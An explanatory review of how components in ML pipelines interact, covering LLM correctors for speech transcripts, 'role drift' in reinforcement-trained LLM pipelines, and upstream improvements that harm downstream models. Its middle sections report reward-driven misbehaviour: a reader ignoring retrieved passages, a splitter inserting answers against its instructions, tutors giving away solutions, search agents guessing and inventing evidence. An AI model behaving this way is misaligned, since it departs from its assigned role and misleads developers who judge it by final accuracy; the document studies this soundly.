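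The remedy, Voice Memory, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a short text file of rules to its input. A language model proposes changes to the file based on scored examples, and the system keeps a change only if it improves the score on held-out recordings. Most of the resulting rules are instructions to leave the recogniser's words alone. With these rules, the share of harmful edits on financial news fell to 35% and the error rate to 4.3%. Correction still did not help on clean speech, where the error rate was 1.9%.

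A speech corrector that rarely changes correct words can still add more errors than it removes, because most of the words it receives are correct. Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, counted the words fixed and broken by a corrector they had trained on a recogniser's errors. On one test set, the recogniser got 50,278 words right and 2,065 wrong, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Used on its own, the corrector fixed 416 (20%) of the wrong words and broke 451 (0.9%) of the right ones.

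If a fraction *w* of words is wrong, and the corrector fixes a fraction *f* of those and breaks a fraction *b* of the others, correction helps only when

*wf* > (1 − *w*)*b*, or equivalently *w* > *b*/(*f* + *b*)

At the rates Koch and colleagues found, the threshold is about 4.3%, and the recogniser had 3.9% of words wrong. These counts leave out extra words, though the corrector sometimes added many. It attached 26 to the end of one sentence that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly. A total error rate doesn't show how many words a corrector fixed and how many it broke, as *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) also points out.

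The threshold helps to explain why correction tends to help more when the recogniser is weaker. In *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to correct transcripts from four sizes of Whisper. It removed 17.6% of the errors made by the smallest version, 9.5% and 7.5% of those made by the next two, and 1.4% of those made by the largest.

Voice Memory's results follow this pattern more loosely. The method made almost no difference on the three sets where Whisper's error rate was below 4.5%, and it helped on the other six. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between Whisper's error rate and the share of recoverable errors that their method removed. However, the nine results in their table give a correlation of only about 0.18. One reason is that the hardest set barely improved, from 25.6% to 25.3%.

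Very poor transcripts may give the corrector too little correct context to work from. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) reports that language models removed a slightly larger share of errors when the original error rate was lower, and attributes this to transcripts with fewer mistakes being easier to correct. Even its best corrected transcripts had 12.9% of words wrong, so the recognisers' error rates were well above the range where the main danger is making correct words wrong. Correction may therefore help most at moderate error rates.

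### Learning one recogniser's errors

A general language model can correct transcripts very well without having been trained on the errors that a particular recogniser tends to make. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested correctors on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. With only three worked examples in its instructions, GPT-5.1 cut the word error rate from 13.5% to 8.9%. Picking the best of the recogniser's five guesses every time would have given 9.6%, so GPT-5.1 must have supplied correct words that those guesses lacked. It did similarly well on recordings of unpublished texts, which it could not have memorised.

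Hao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the recogniser's guesses paired with the correct transcripts. It reduced the error rate only to 13.4% and left 97.3% of sentences unchanged. The recogniser had been trained on the same sentences, so its guesses for them probably contained few mistakes, and the corrector may have learned to copy its input, a problem that jackknifing is designed to prevent. The result therefore does not show that training on a recogniser's errors is useless.

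Ma and colleagues had the same problem with one of their recognisers, a Transducer trained on audiobooks. It made so few errors on its training recordings that a corrector had almost nothing to learn from. They therefore masked parts of the audio to cause more mistakes. They trained one corrector on the Transducer's errors and another on Whisper's, then ran the second on the Transducer's output. The table gives word error rates on clean and harder audiobook recordings.

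| Recogniser | Corrector trained on | Clean | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | No corrector | 3.52% | 7.37% |
| Whisper | Whisper's errors | 2.90% | 6.39% |
| Transducer | No corrector | 2.79% | 6.90% |
| Transducer | Whisper's errors | 3.86% | 7.72% |
| Transducer | Transducer's errors | 2.54% | 6.37% |

The Transducer recognised these recordings more accurately than Whisper. But replacing Whisper with the Transducer and keeping the old corrector would have raised the error rate on clean speech from 2.90% to 3.86%, a real example of a better recogniser making the whole system worse when the corrector stays the same. With a new corrector trained on the Transducer's errors, the rate would have fallen to 2.54%. The Transducer's low error rate alone cannot explain the harm, because the new corrector helped at that same error rate.

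The corrector learned about the format of the recogniser's output as well as its errors. The recogniser listed its guesses from most to least likely. When Ma and colleagues reversed the order of Whisper's guesses, the error rate on clean speech rose from 2.90% to 3.50%, which eliminated nearly all the benefit of correction. A new recogniser that ranks its guesses differently could cause a similar problem even if it made the same mistakes.

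The harm disappeared when Ma and colleagues restricted the Whisper corrector to choosing among the Transducer's guesses and factored in the recogniser's confidence in each guess. The error rates were 2.62% and 6.65%, lower than with no corrector. A corrector trained on the Transducer's errors and restricted in the same way still did better, at 2.42% and 6.15%.

The newer study by Koch and colleagues also tried a corrector on a recogniser other than the one that had produced its training errors, and it improved the transcripts. Their system does not simply accept the corrector's text. Slightly simplified, it chooses the transcript *a* with the highest value of

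log *p*(*a* | audio) + *λ* log *q*(*a* | guesses)

where *p* is the recogniser's probability for the transcript, *q* is the corrector's, averaged over the recogniser's guesses, and *λ* sets the corrector's influence. A correction that fits the sound badly gets a low value of *p* and usually loses. On the recogniser whose errors it had learned, this method fixed 554 words and broke 131, compared with 416 and 451 for the corrector alone.

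The variety of the training errors may also have helped the corrector to transfer. Koch and colleagues turned a large body of text into synthetic speech and ran the recogniser on it, disturbing the process by, for instance, masking parts of the audio and replacing random words. Training on the resulting errors worked clearly better than training on errors invented by simple rules. But it made no difference whether the errors came from their basic recogniser or from a version with extra training on synthetic speech, so the corrector apparently needed realistic errors but not those of one exact version of the recogniser.

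## When a component learns to do without an unreliable partner

A corrector that tolerates or compensates for a speech recogniser's mistakes still works from the recogniser's output. In bypass, a component no longer needs its partner, which may be the model before or after it.

Changing the upstream output shows whether a downstream model has bypassed its partner or only become tolerant of its errors. A model that has bypassed its partner doesn't respond to the change at all, whereas a tolerant one still responds a little.

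Ignoring a partner helps only if the component has another source of information. Suppose the downstream model in the earlier worked example, which receives the report *u* = *x* + 2 + *e*, has a second estimate of *x* with independent noise of variance 0.1. The best linear rule weights each source by the inverse of its noise variance, and the long-run average counts as a source with a variance of 1. The weight on the report is then 1/(1 + 1 + 10), or about 0.08, compared with 0.5 without the second source, although the report is just as reliable. The mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.08. But if the second source later goes out of date and reads one degree too high, the error rises to 0.78, which is worse than using the report alone.

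A language model's second source is its memory, meaning the facts it absorbed in training.

### A reader that stops following its passages

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) studied two pipelines of language models in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* and found a different form of bypass in each. They call the problem role drift, which means that a component departs from the job its instructions assign while the system's final accuracy holds steady or improves.

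Both pipelines were trained by reinforcement learning. The system attempts each question several times and receives a reward based only on the final answer. Training then makes the outputs from attempts with above-average rewards more likely. This method can train a whole chain of models at once, even when the steps between them are not differentiable, but the reward does not show what each component contributed.

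The first pipeline answers yes/no questions from Wikipedia. One model rewrites the question as a search query, and a retriever that matches words fetches a passage. A second model, the reader, receives the question and the passage and gives the answer. It is instructed to use the passage, to say so if the passage doesn't support an answer, and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with it. Training changes the two language models but not the retriever, which sometimes fetches the wrong passage. Cao and colleagues argue that answering from memory is then often safer than relying on the passage, so the reward reinforces it.

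The researchers alter the passages to test whether the reader relies on them or on its memory. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada but are otherwise unchanged. A reader that follows them answers no, while one that relies on memory still answers yes. The evidence-following score is the share of questions on which the reader's answer matches the altered passages.

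Over ten rounds of training, accuracy on the normal questions rose while evidence-following fell from 0.86 to about 0.54 (0.589 in the paper's results table, averaged over three runs). Cao and colleagues say a reader that ignored the passages entirely would score about 0.51.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the bypass was only partial. The trained reader got 44.7% of questions right with the retrieved passages and 18.7% with unrelated ones, so it was still using the retriever's output. Before any of this training, the model scored 0.659 for following evidence with the same instructions. Supervised training probably raised this to 0.86, and reinforcement learning then seems to have brought it slightly below where it started.

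Some of the gain in accuracy may come from guessing rather than memory. The reader got fewer than half of the yes/no questions right, which is worse than chance, probably because it often declined to answer. The reward treats a refusal like a wrong answer, so a reader can raise its score by guessing. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) reports direct evidence of this in search agents, which are language models that decide for themselves what to look up and when to stop. The researchers deleted the evidence for a set of questions and allowed the agent to abstain. It abstained 47% of the time before training on final answers and 3% to 14% afterwards.

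### A question-splitter that covers for a weak solver

In the second pipeline, the earlier component compensates for the later one. A splitter receives a complex question with supporting passages and writes two to four simpler sub-questions. A solver answers them in order, and its last answer is the system's answer. Cao and colleagues deliberately made the solver weak, with 0.5 billion parameters compared with the splitter's 7 billion.

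The splitter's instructions are to leave the answering to the solver and to write a placeholder such as "#1" where a sub-question depends on an earlier answer. One test question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The splitter's first sub-question was where Imperial, Texas, is. But its next two named Pecos County, which it had found in the passages, instead of a placeholder, so the solver no longer had to work out the first step.

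The share of sub-questions containing such an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The reader's tendency to follow evidence had declined gradually, but this share tripled in a single round after the fourth. A weak solver often fails on an abstract sub-question but can copy a name it has just been given, so inserting answers raises the reward immediately.

Language models trained as tutors behave similarly. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to help a simulated student, itself a language model, with mathematics problems. When the reward depended only on whether the student then solved the problem, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. A moderate penalty for poor teaching reduced this to 25.1%. The improvement in the student's success rate fell only from 36.2 to 30.9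 percentage points, perhaps because this student could use hints.

Removing the reward for bypass may not stop it. In a follow-up, *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so giving away the solution no longer helped. The trained tutor still gave it away in 61% of conversations when no rule prohibited this, and in 31% when rules prohibited giving away solutions and making factual errors. The student's measured gain was almost the same in both conditions. The researchers write that training does not remove a behavior that carries no penalty. The comparison used one training run per condition and a small tutor model.

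One component can also end up doing nearly all the work even when its partner is no weaker. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a planner and a reasoner that take turns on mathematics problems, share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. After training on final answers, the reasoner often returned blanks or summaries of the planner's text. Blocking the planner's access to the reasoner's contributions also had much less effect on what the planner wrote next than it had before training.

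Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to the training formula, which divides each attempt's credit by its number of turns. The shorter of two equally successful attempts usually gets more reinforcement per turn, and empty contributions shorten conversations. Accuracy was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three questions in 500. Their method, which removes the division and rewards contributions that influence later steps, reached 78.4%.

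### A penalty for leaving the role

Cao and colleagues' remedy is a penalty called Role Anchor, which compares how the same model behaves under two sets of instructions. The role prompt describes the component's job, and the neutral prompt leaves out the part that matters. For the reader, the neutral prompt asks only for a concise answer to the question. The difference in the model's predictions is the role utility:

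*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, neutral prompt)

Here *h* is the text so far, *v* is a possible next token (a word or part of a word), and *p* is the probability the model gives it. A positive value means the role prompt makes the token more likely.

Adding the same amount to every token's utility would not change which tokens the prompt favours. The method therefore takes the five most likely tokens and subtracts their average utility from each, which gives a centred utility *ū*. The penalty is

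*L* = average of (*ū* − *ū*₀)²

where *ū*₀ is the centred utility in a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The average runs over the five tokens and over all positions in the output. Training then maximises the reward minus *λL*, with *L* added up over the components, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that after the Mount Diablo swap only "yes" and "no" are likely answers. Before reinforcement learning, the reader gives "no" a probability of 0.5 under the neutral prompt and 0.8 under the role prompt. The utilities are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for "no" and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for "yes". Centring them gives 0.69 and −0.69. If training then reduces the probability of "no" to 0.2 under both prompts, the role prompt no longer has any effect, so both utilities are zero and the penalty is 0.69², or 0.48.

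However, the penalty preserves the effect of the prompt, not the behaviour. In this example the role prompt multiplied the odds of "no" by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If training lowered the probability under the neutral prompt to 0.1, the same fourfold effect would raise it only to 0.31. The penalty would still be zero, even though the reader would usually contradict the passages. Developers would still need direct tests such as the altered passages. They would also need access to the model's weights, which rules out models that a supplier offers only as an online service.

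### What the penalty costs

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept both components close to their original behaviour but reduced accuracy. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Reward for final answer only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader pipeline: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader pipeline: evidence-following | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader pipeline: accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
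| Splitter pipeline: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Splitter pipeline: sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The loss in the reader pipeline is about 12 of the 176 test questions. In the splitter pipeline, training on final answers alone had raised accuracy by 0.310, but with the penalty it raised accuracy by only 0.057. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The average gains imply 82%, so the 86% is probably the average of the percentages from the three runs.

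They treat the missing 86% of the improvement as the share that depended on bypass. That is probably too high, because the penalty may also prevent useful learning. As they strengthened the penalty, inserted answers became rarer almost steadily, but accuracy fell at intermediate strengths and partly recovered, to 0.35, at the highest. If the penalty had reduced accuracy only by stopping insertions, accuracy should not have recovered. The main runs used that same highest strength but reached only 0.297. With 0.35 instead, the loss would be about 65% of the gain.

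The comparison of penalty strengths in the reader pipeline has a similar inconsistency. Its runs without a penalty had an accuracy of 0.34 and evidence-following of 0.75, but the main results give 0.447 and 0.589 for what should be the same condition. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It lists the comparison runs separately from the three-run experiments, so they may be single runs that happened to drift less.

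The paper claims that a very weak penalty improves both accuracy and evidence-following, but the accuracy gain depends on the choice of baseline. At the weakest setting, accuracy was 0.41, which is above one baseline (0.34) but below the other (0.447), so the gain may only reflect a poor comparison run. Evidence-following was 0.90, an improvement over either baseline.

All the models in both pipelines came from the Qwen2.5 family and had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. With a stronger solver, the splitter would gain less by inserting answers. The experiments therefore show that bypass can produce most of a pipeline's improvement, but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems.

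### Do other readers ignore what they retrieve?

Several studies of search agents support this. Many of them examine Search-R1, an open agent trained on whether its final answer matches the correct one. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained this way sometimes skipped searching and answered from memory, repeated a query, or issued an invalid one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, attempts containing any of these faults produced the correct answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest. Hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so the gap probably overstates the harm the faults do. In a case study in *SOAR* (2026), Search-R1 failed to find evidence, invented it, and still reached the right answer, so the reward would reinforce the invention.

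Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used another language model to judge whether an agent's written reasoning made proper use of what it had just retrieved. Two versions of Search-R1 had nearly equal accuracy, 48.0% and 48.8%, but their reasoning scored 0.685 and 0.241. Final accuracy is clearly a poor guide to an agent's written reasoning. The low score doesn't prove that the second version ignored the evidence, because it may have used the passages without writing much about them. Its final answer appeared in the reasoning before it only 3% of the time.

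Altering the evidence is a more direct test, and the results conflict with those of Cao and colleagues. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) took questions that agents had answered correctly after searching, then replaced the key fact in the retrieved text. Search-R1, which is trained on final answers, kept its original answer only about 5% of the time. The same models without that training kept theirs 6% to 7% of the time, so the training had made them slightly more responsive to evidence.

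Differences in the quality of the second source could explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues used open-ended questions, and the smaller of their two models got only 14% of them right without searching, so its memory was a poor alternative to the retrieved text. With yes/no questions, even a reader that knows nothing can guess correctly half the time. Cheng and colleagues also excluded questions that the agent answered without searching, which would include the clearest cases of bypass.

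Models that have had no such training don't usually ignore what they read. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed a single source at least 94% of the time. But the style of the source matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often reject a brief false statement in favour of memory, but accept a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time. The altered Mount Diablo passage is very brief, which may lower evidence-following scores in general, but its brevity cannot explain why the score fell during training, since Cao and colleagues used the same test throughout.

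Training on final answers can even make an agent rely too heavily on retrieved text. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the documents and left the true source in place. Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously got right, four to five percentage points more often than the model it was trained from. It tended to stop searching as soon as any passage stated an answer. A reward for the final answer thus favours whichever source produced correct answers with the least effort in training, which may be memory or the first passage found.

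### Whether higher accuracy justifies bypass

One could argue that if a system answers more questions correctly, it doesn't matter which component is responsible. A reader that relies on all retrieved text performs badly when the retriever is poor, and some developers deliberately train readers to resist misleading text, as in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025).

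*TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. On a set of computer science questions, its model scored 68.0% from memory alone but only 63.6% when it also received five retrieved passages. Varshney and Yadav then trained the model partly on questions for which the retriever had missed the evidence, with the correct answer as the target, and it scored 68.2%. When they added the right passage to those training examples, it scored only 61.9%, because a model whose training passages always contain the answer gets no practice at answering when retrieval fails.

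This result supports a narrower kind of independence than the one Cao and colleagues measured. Varshney and Yadav's reader learned to use memory when the passages lacked the answer, whereas the Mount Diablo reader used memory even when the passages contained an answer that contradicted it. The best policy probably depends on the task, and *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blindly trusting either memory or passages can do harm. Also, 68.2% is almost exactly what the computer science model scored with no retriever, so in that case the developers could have removed the retriever and saved the cost of running it.

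Cao and colleagues reply that developers add a retriever for cases in which memory fails, such as when a fact has changed since training. The altered passages imitate those cases. If changes like the one to Mount Diablo's entry were real, the reader trained only on final answers would have been right 59% of the time, and the reader trained with the penalty 87%. On ordinary test questions, the first reader scores 6.7 percentage points higher. Developers whose documents never change might reasonably prefer it, but those who run a retriever to keep answers current would choose the wrong reader if they looked only at accuracy on ordinary questions.

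The accuracy gained from a shortcut may also not carry over to new material. *MemLife* (2026) describes a reader that answers questions from stored notes on long videos. When its training rewarded only accuracy, it learned to answer after a single search. Its accuracy then improved on familiar data but fell on a different test set.

If developers replaced the weak solver with a strong one, a splitter that still inserted answers would leave the new solver little to do, wasting much of the upgrade. The splitter would also remain the expensive part of the system, although one reason to split questions is to let cheaper models do the work in parallel. Cao and colleagues make the argument about cost but did not test a replacement solver.

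Varshney and Yadav retrained a retriever on its own failures, which unexpectedly made it worse, and ran the same reader with the old and new versions. The reader relied on the retriever much more for some questions than for others. With the new version, the reader's accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 62.1% to 60.6%. On questions about research papers, which the original model could rarely answer from memory, it fell from 81.4% to 61.8%.

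## Improvements that make later models worse even after retraining

In the courier example, correcting the upstream model harmed customers only until someone retrained the downstream model. A stronger claim is that some upstream improvements are self-defeating, meaning that the harm continues even after the downstream model is retrained.

Some improvements make a later model worse only until it is retrained. Suppose one upstream model outputs *y* + *e* and another outputs *y* − *e*, where *y* is the true value and *e* is a random error with a variance of 1. A downstream model that averages the two outputs is always exactly right. If the first upstream model becomes perfect, the average becomes *y* − *e*/2 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. (Image captioning has a similar problem, called non-monotonic error, in which correcting one component's output makes the caption worse.)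 Retraining removes the harm here because the downstream model learns to use only the perfect output, which returns its error to 0.

Retraining works here because the new reports still contain all the information in the old ones. Subtracting *y* − *e* from *y* gives *e*, so the downstream model could reconstruct the old report *y* + *e* and keep using its old rule. Whenever the old reports can be reconstructed, a sufficiently flexible downstream model with enough training data cannot end up worse. An upstream change can therefore do lasting harm only if the new output has lost some useful information or training fails to find the rule the downstream model now needs.

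### A definition and a misprint

Wu and colleagues make the idea of a self-defeating improvement precise. Developers replace an upstream model *v* with *v*′, retrain the models downstream of it with the same learning algorithms, and score the old and new versions of each model on a fixed test set. If *w* is a downstream model and *w*′ its retrained version, the improvement is self-defeating when the test losses (lower is better) satisfy:

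loss(*v*′) < loss(*v*) and, for at least one *w*, loss(*w*′) > loss(*w*)

The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the definition given here, which follows the paper's prose and experiments. The formula has loss(*w*′) ≤ loss(*w*), which would mean the downstream model improved or stayed the same. It also joins the two conditions with "implies" instead of "and", so a change that made the upstream model worse would satisfy it automatically.

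An improvement to an upstream model counts as self-defeating if it makes even one downstream model worse, so an update that helps 99 of 100 downstream models can still qualify.

### Three places where the loss can arise

To locate the cause, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable loss into three parts. Let *R* be its average loss and *R*\* the lowest loss that any method could achieve on the task. Between these lie two intermediate values. *R*† is the loss of the best possible downstream model that has to work from the upstream model's output. *R*ₕ is the loss of the best model within the family that training can choose from, such as all linear rules. Then

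*R* − *R*\* = (*R*† − *R*\*) + (*R*ₕ − *R*†) + (*R* − *R*ₕ)

The bracketed terms are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If an upstream improvement raises *R*, at least one of these terms must have grown.

The upstream error grows when the new output is less useful for the downstream task, however well the downstream model uses it. For example, an upstream model might turn photographs into lists of numbers that separate cats from dogs. It could become better at this by giving all dogs nearly the same numbers. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds would then have almost no information to distinguish them, and neither more data nor a larger model would help. Wu and colleagues cite a real example from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), who found that some training techniques made image classifiers more accurate on their original task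 but less useful for others.

The approximation error grows when the new output requires a kind of rule that the downstream model cannot represent. Suppose a third of a factory's parts are 2 mm too narrow, a third are correct and a third are 2 mm too wide. An upstream model uses a photograph to estimate each part's deviation, but it cannot tell narrow from wide, so it reports only the size of the deviation, which is 2, 0 and 2 for the three kinds. A downstream model that rejects every part with a reported deviation above a single cut-off makes no mistakes with the cut-off at 1. A perfect upstream model would report −2, 0 and 2, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both of the other values. Even after retraining, the downstream model would misjudge a third of the parts.

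A downstream model with two cut-offs could use the perfect reports, but it would need more examples to learn where both belong. If it trains on six random parts, there is a 17% chance that they will include no narrow parts or no wide ones, and the model may then let the missing kind through. With the old upstream model the two kinds looked alike, so one example of either would have been enough for the downstream model to learn to reject both. The better upstream model therefore increases estimation error, which also covers failures of the training procedure to find the best available rule. Wu and colleagues illustrate both downstream errors with points on a plane. They use a linear classifier for approximation error and a quadratic classifier with six training examples for estimation error.

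Learning-augmented algorithms are conventional algorithms that use a learned model's predictions. Theorists commonly measure such an algorithm against the best possible solution to the problem it receives. In a chain, however, each component's output helps define the next component's problem. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that a chain can therefore fall short of the best overall result even if each component performs perfectly by this measure.

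### Two upstream models that depend on each other

A downstream model may receive the outputs of two upstream models, *u* and *v*, and the best version of *v* then depends on *u*. Wu and colleagues account for this by splitting the upstream error again. Let *R*†(*u*, *v*) be the loss of the best possible downstream model that receives both outputs, and let *v*ᵤ be the ideal partner for *u*. Then

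*R*†(*u*, *v*) − *R*\* = [*R*†(*u*, *v*) − *R*†(*u*, *v*ᵤ)] + [*R*†(*u*, *v*ᵤ) − *R*\*]

The first bracket is the upstream compatibility error, the extra loss from pairing *u* with *v* instead of with the model that works best with *u*. The second is the loss that would remain even with that best model. Improving *u* can change which model works best with it, so that the existing *v* fits less well than before.

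Improving an upstream model can make a downstream model worse, even after retraining, if the change makes two upstream models too alike. Suppose models *u* and *v* both estimate a quantity *x*, which has a variance of 1. The noise in their reports is independent, with a variance of 2 for *u* and 1 for *v*. The best linear rule that combines the reports has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + 1 + ½) = 0.4. The team responsible for *u* then notices that *v* is more accurate and replaces *u* with a copy of it. The error of *u* falls from 2 to 1, but the downstream model now receives the same report twice, and its lowest possible error rises to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Retraining cannot restore the independent evidence that the old *u* supplied.

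Improving one of two models whose errors cancel can also make the downstream model worse even after retraining, but only when an upstream model's target differs from the downstream model's. Suppose a system needs the gap between two cars, *y*₁ − *y*₂. The upstream models output *y*₁ + *e* and *y*₂ + *e*, sharing the error *e* because both use the same shaking camera. Subtracting the outputs gives the exact gap. If someone makes the first model perfect, the downstream model receives *y*₁ and *y*₂ + *e* and can no longer remove *e*. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *e* are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the downstream model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 1 without retraining. Retraining reduces it only to 0.5, by halving the weight on the second output. In the earlier example with *y* + *e* and *y* − *e*, the improved model output the quantity the system needed, so the retrained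 downstream model could copy it.

That difference reveals a gap in one of Wu and colleagues' examples. Two upstream models sort points on a plane into positive and negative. Their errors are anti-correlated, meaning that one model tends to be right where the other is wrong, and a downstream model combines their yes/no answers into perfect predictions. An error-free version of one upstream model, *u*, then replaces the old one, and Wu and colleagues say that the downstream model no longer receives the information it needs. Their wording suggests that all three models have the same target. If they did, the downstream model could copy the new *u* and be right every time, so the example works only if *u*'s correct answers differ from the downstream model's. Wu and colleagues do mention a realistic case with separate but linked targets, in which one model predicts whether a user will click on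 an advertisement and another predicts whether the user will buy the product.

*From Outcomes to Components* (2026) counts how often errors cancel in a different setting. A language model proposes repairs by deciding which origin–destination pairs to adjust and what multiplier to apply to the demand between them. The researchers replaced each decision with a corrected one, separately and together, in 114 proposals. In six proposals, correcting either decision alone made the result worse, but correcting both made it better. In 76 proposals, correcting one decision increased the benefit of correcting the other. The test had no downstream model to retrain, so it measured only the immediate effect of a correction.

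### Detecting cars and pedestrians from stereo images

Wu and colleagues tested the stronger claim on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. An upstream model takes images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far that point shifts between the two images. Near objects shift more than distant ones, and depth equals a constant divided by disparity. A fixed formula converts the disparities into a 3D point cloud, in which one downstream model finds cars and another finds pedestrians.

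The researchers trained two versions of the upstream model that differed only in the error they minimised. The old version minimised average depth error, and the new one minimised average disparity error. Because depth is inversely proportional to disparity, the same small disparity error causes a depth error about four times as large at 40 metres as at 20. Training on depth error therefore puts more emphasis on distant points. The test measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 with the old version to 1.21 with the new one.

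They then used the driving dataset KITTI to train new detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted three-dimensional box overlaps the true one enough. The last column shows the score with true disparities as input.

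| Task | Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four three-dimensional scores fell, even though the detectors had trained on the new output. All four fell when the researchers scored the same tasks in a bird's-eye view, which ignores height. Frustum PointNet's score for pedestrians, which had not changed in three dimensions, dropped from 50.49 to 48.29 in the bird's-eye view.

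Wu and colleagues attribute the decline in car detection to greater upstream error at long range. The new model reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but increased it from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres. (The caption to these figures swaps the two models.) Most cars in the dataset are fairly far away, so the new model improved at distances where there were fewer cars to detect. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by scoring near and distant cars separately.

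Pedestrian detection needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were more accurate. But the detector was trained on pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the distant ones had become noisier, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. The worse results would then come from the downstream approximation or estimation error.

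They tested this by removing distant pedestrians (more than 20 metres away) from the training data. Both detectors then scored higher with the new upstream model than with the old one (34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN, and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet). The new model's output had contained the useful information, but the detectors had failed to use it. The experiment does not separate approximation error, which a larger detector might fix, from estimation error, which more training data might fix.

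Restricting the training data helped Frustum PointNet more than Point-RCNN. With Point-RCNN, the reversal came partly from a drop in the old upstream model's score, from 34.42 to 30.53, when the detector was trained without distant examples. The new upstream model with restricted training therefore only about matched the old one with full training. With Frustum PointNet, the same comparison shows a gain from 43.02 to 46.14. A detector trained only on nearby pedestrians may also miss distant ones, which this test did not count but a moving car might need to detect.

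The evidence for lasting harm is therefore moderate. The car scores fell by only about one point, and the tables give one figure per condition without showing how much the scores vary between training runs. The bird's-eye scores come from the same detectors, so they add little independent support. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is stronger evidence, but it occurred with only one of the two detectors, and all the results come from one dataset.

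Whether a new upstream model counts as an improvement also depends on the measure. Wu and colleagues judged both upstream models by disparity error, which they had trained only the new one to minimise. They do not report the depth error of either. Given how the old model was trained, it probably had the lower depth error. If so, a team that used that measure would have judged the new model worse and never installed it.

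True disparities raised Point-RCNN's score for cars from 39.91 to 68.06, so more accurate depth can help this system. The harm came from replacing one imperfect model with another whose remaining errors were in places that hurt detection more.

### Image generators trained on better autoencoders

Newer evidence for the stronger claim comes from image generators. Many of them contain an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. A diffusion model learns from the latents of real images to produce new latents by gradually removing noise, and the decoder turns these into new images. The encoder is therefore upstream of the diffusion model during training, although it is not used when the finished system generates an image. In the comparisons below, researchers trained a new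 diffusion model for each autoencoder, so the results reflect performance after retraining.

Chugunov, Nakhodnov and Alanov (2026), in *GuaVAE*, tuned the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to produce latents that a diffusion model could learn more easily. The tuned version reproduced images less faithfully. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels, fell from 26.91 to 24.37, which means roughly 1.8 times the squared error. But the images generated by a new diffusion model improved. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 37.02 to 24.27 (lower is better). Moving from the tuned autoencoder to the original therefore improves reconstruction but makes generation much worse.

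With the strongest tuning, pixel accuracy fell further, to 23.93, but the generated pictures became slightly worse, with an FID of 25.08, so poorer reconstruction did not itself cause the improvement. The original autoencoder was still at a disadvantage with a larger diffusion model, where the FID was 17.46 with the original and 10.29 with another tuned version.

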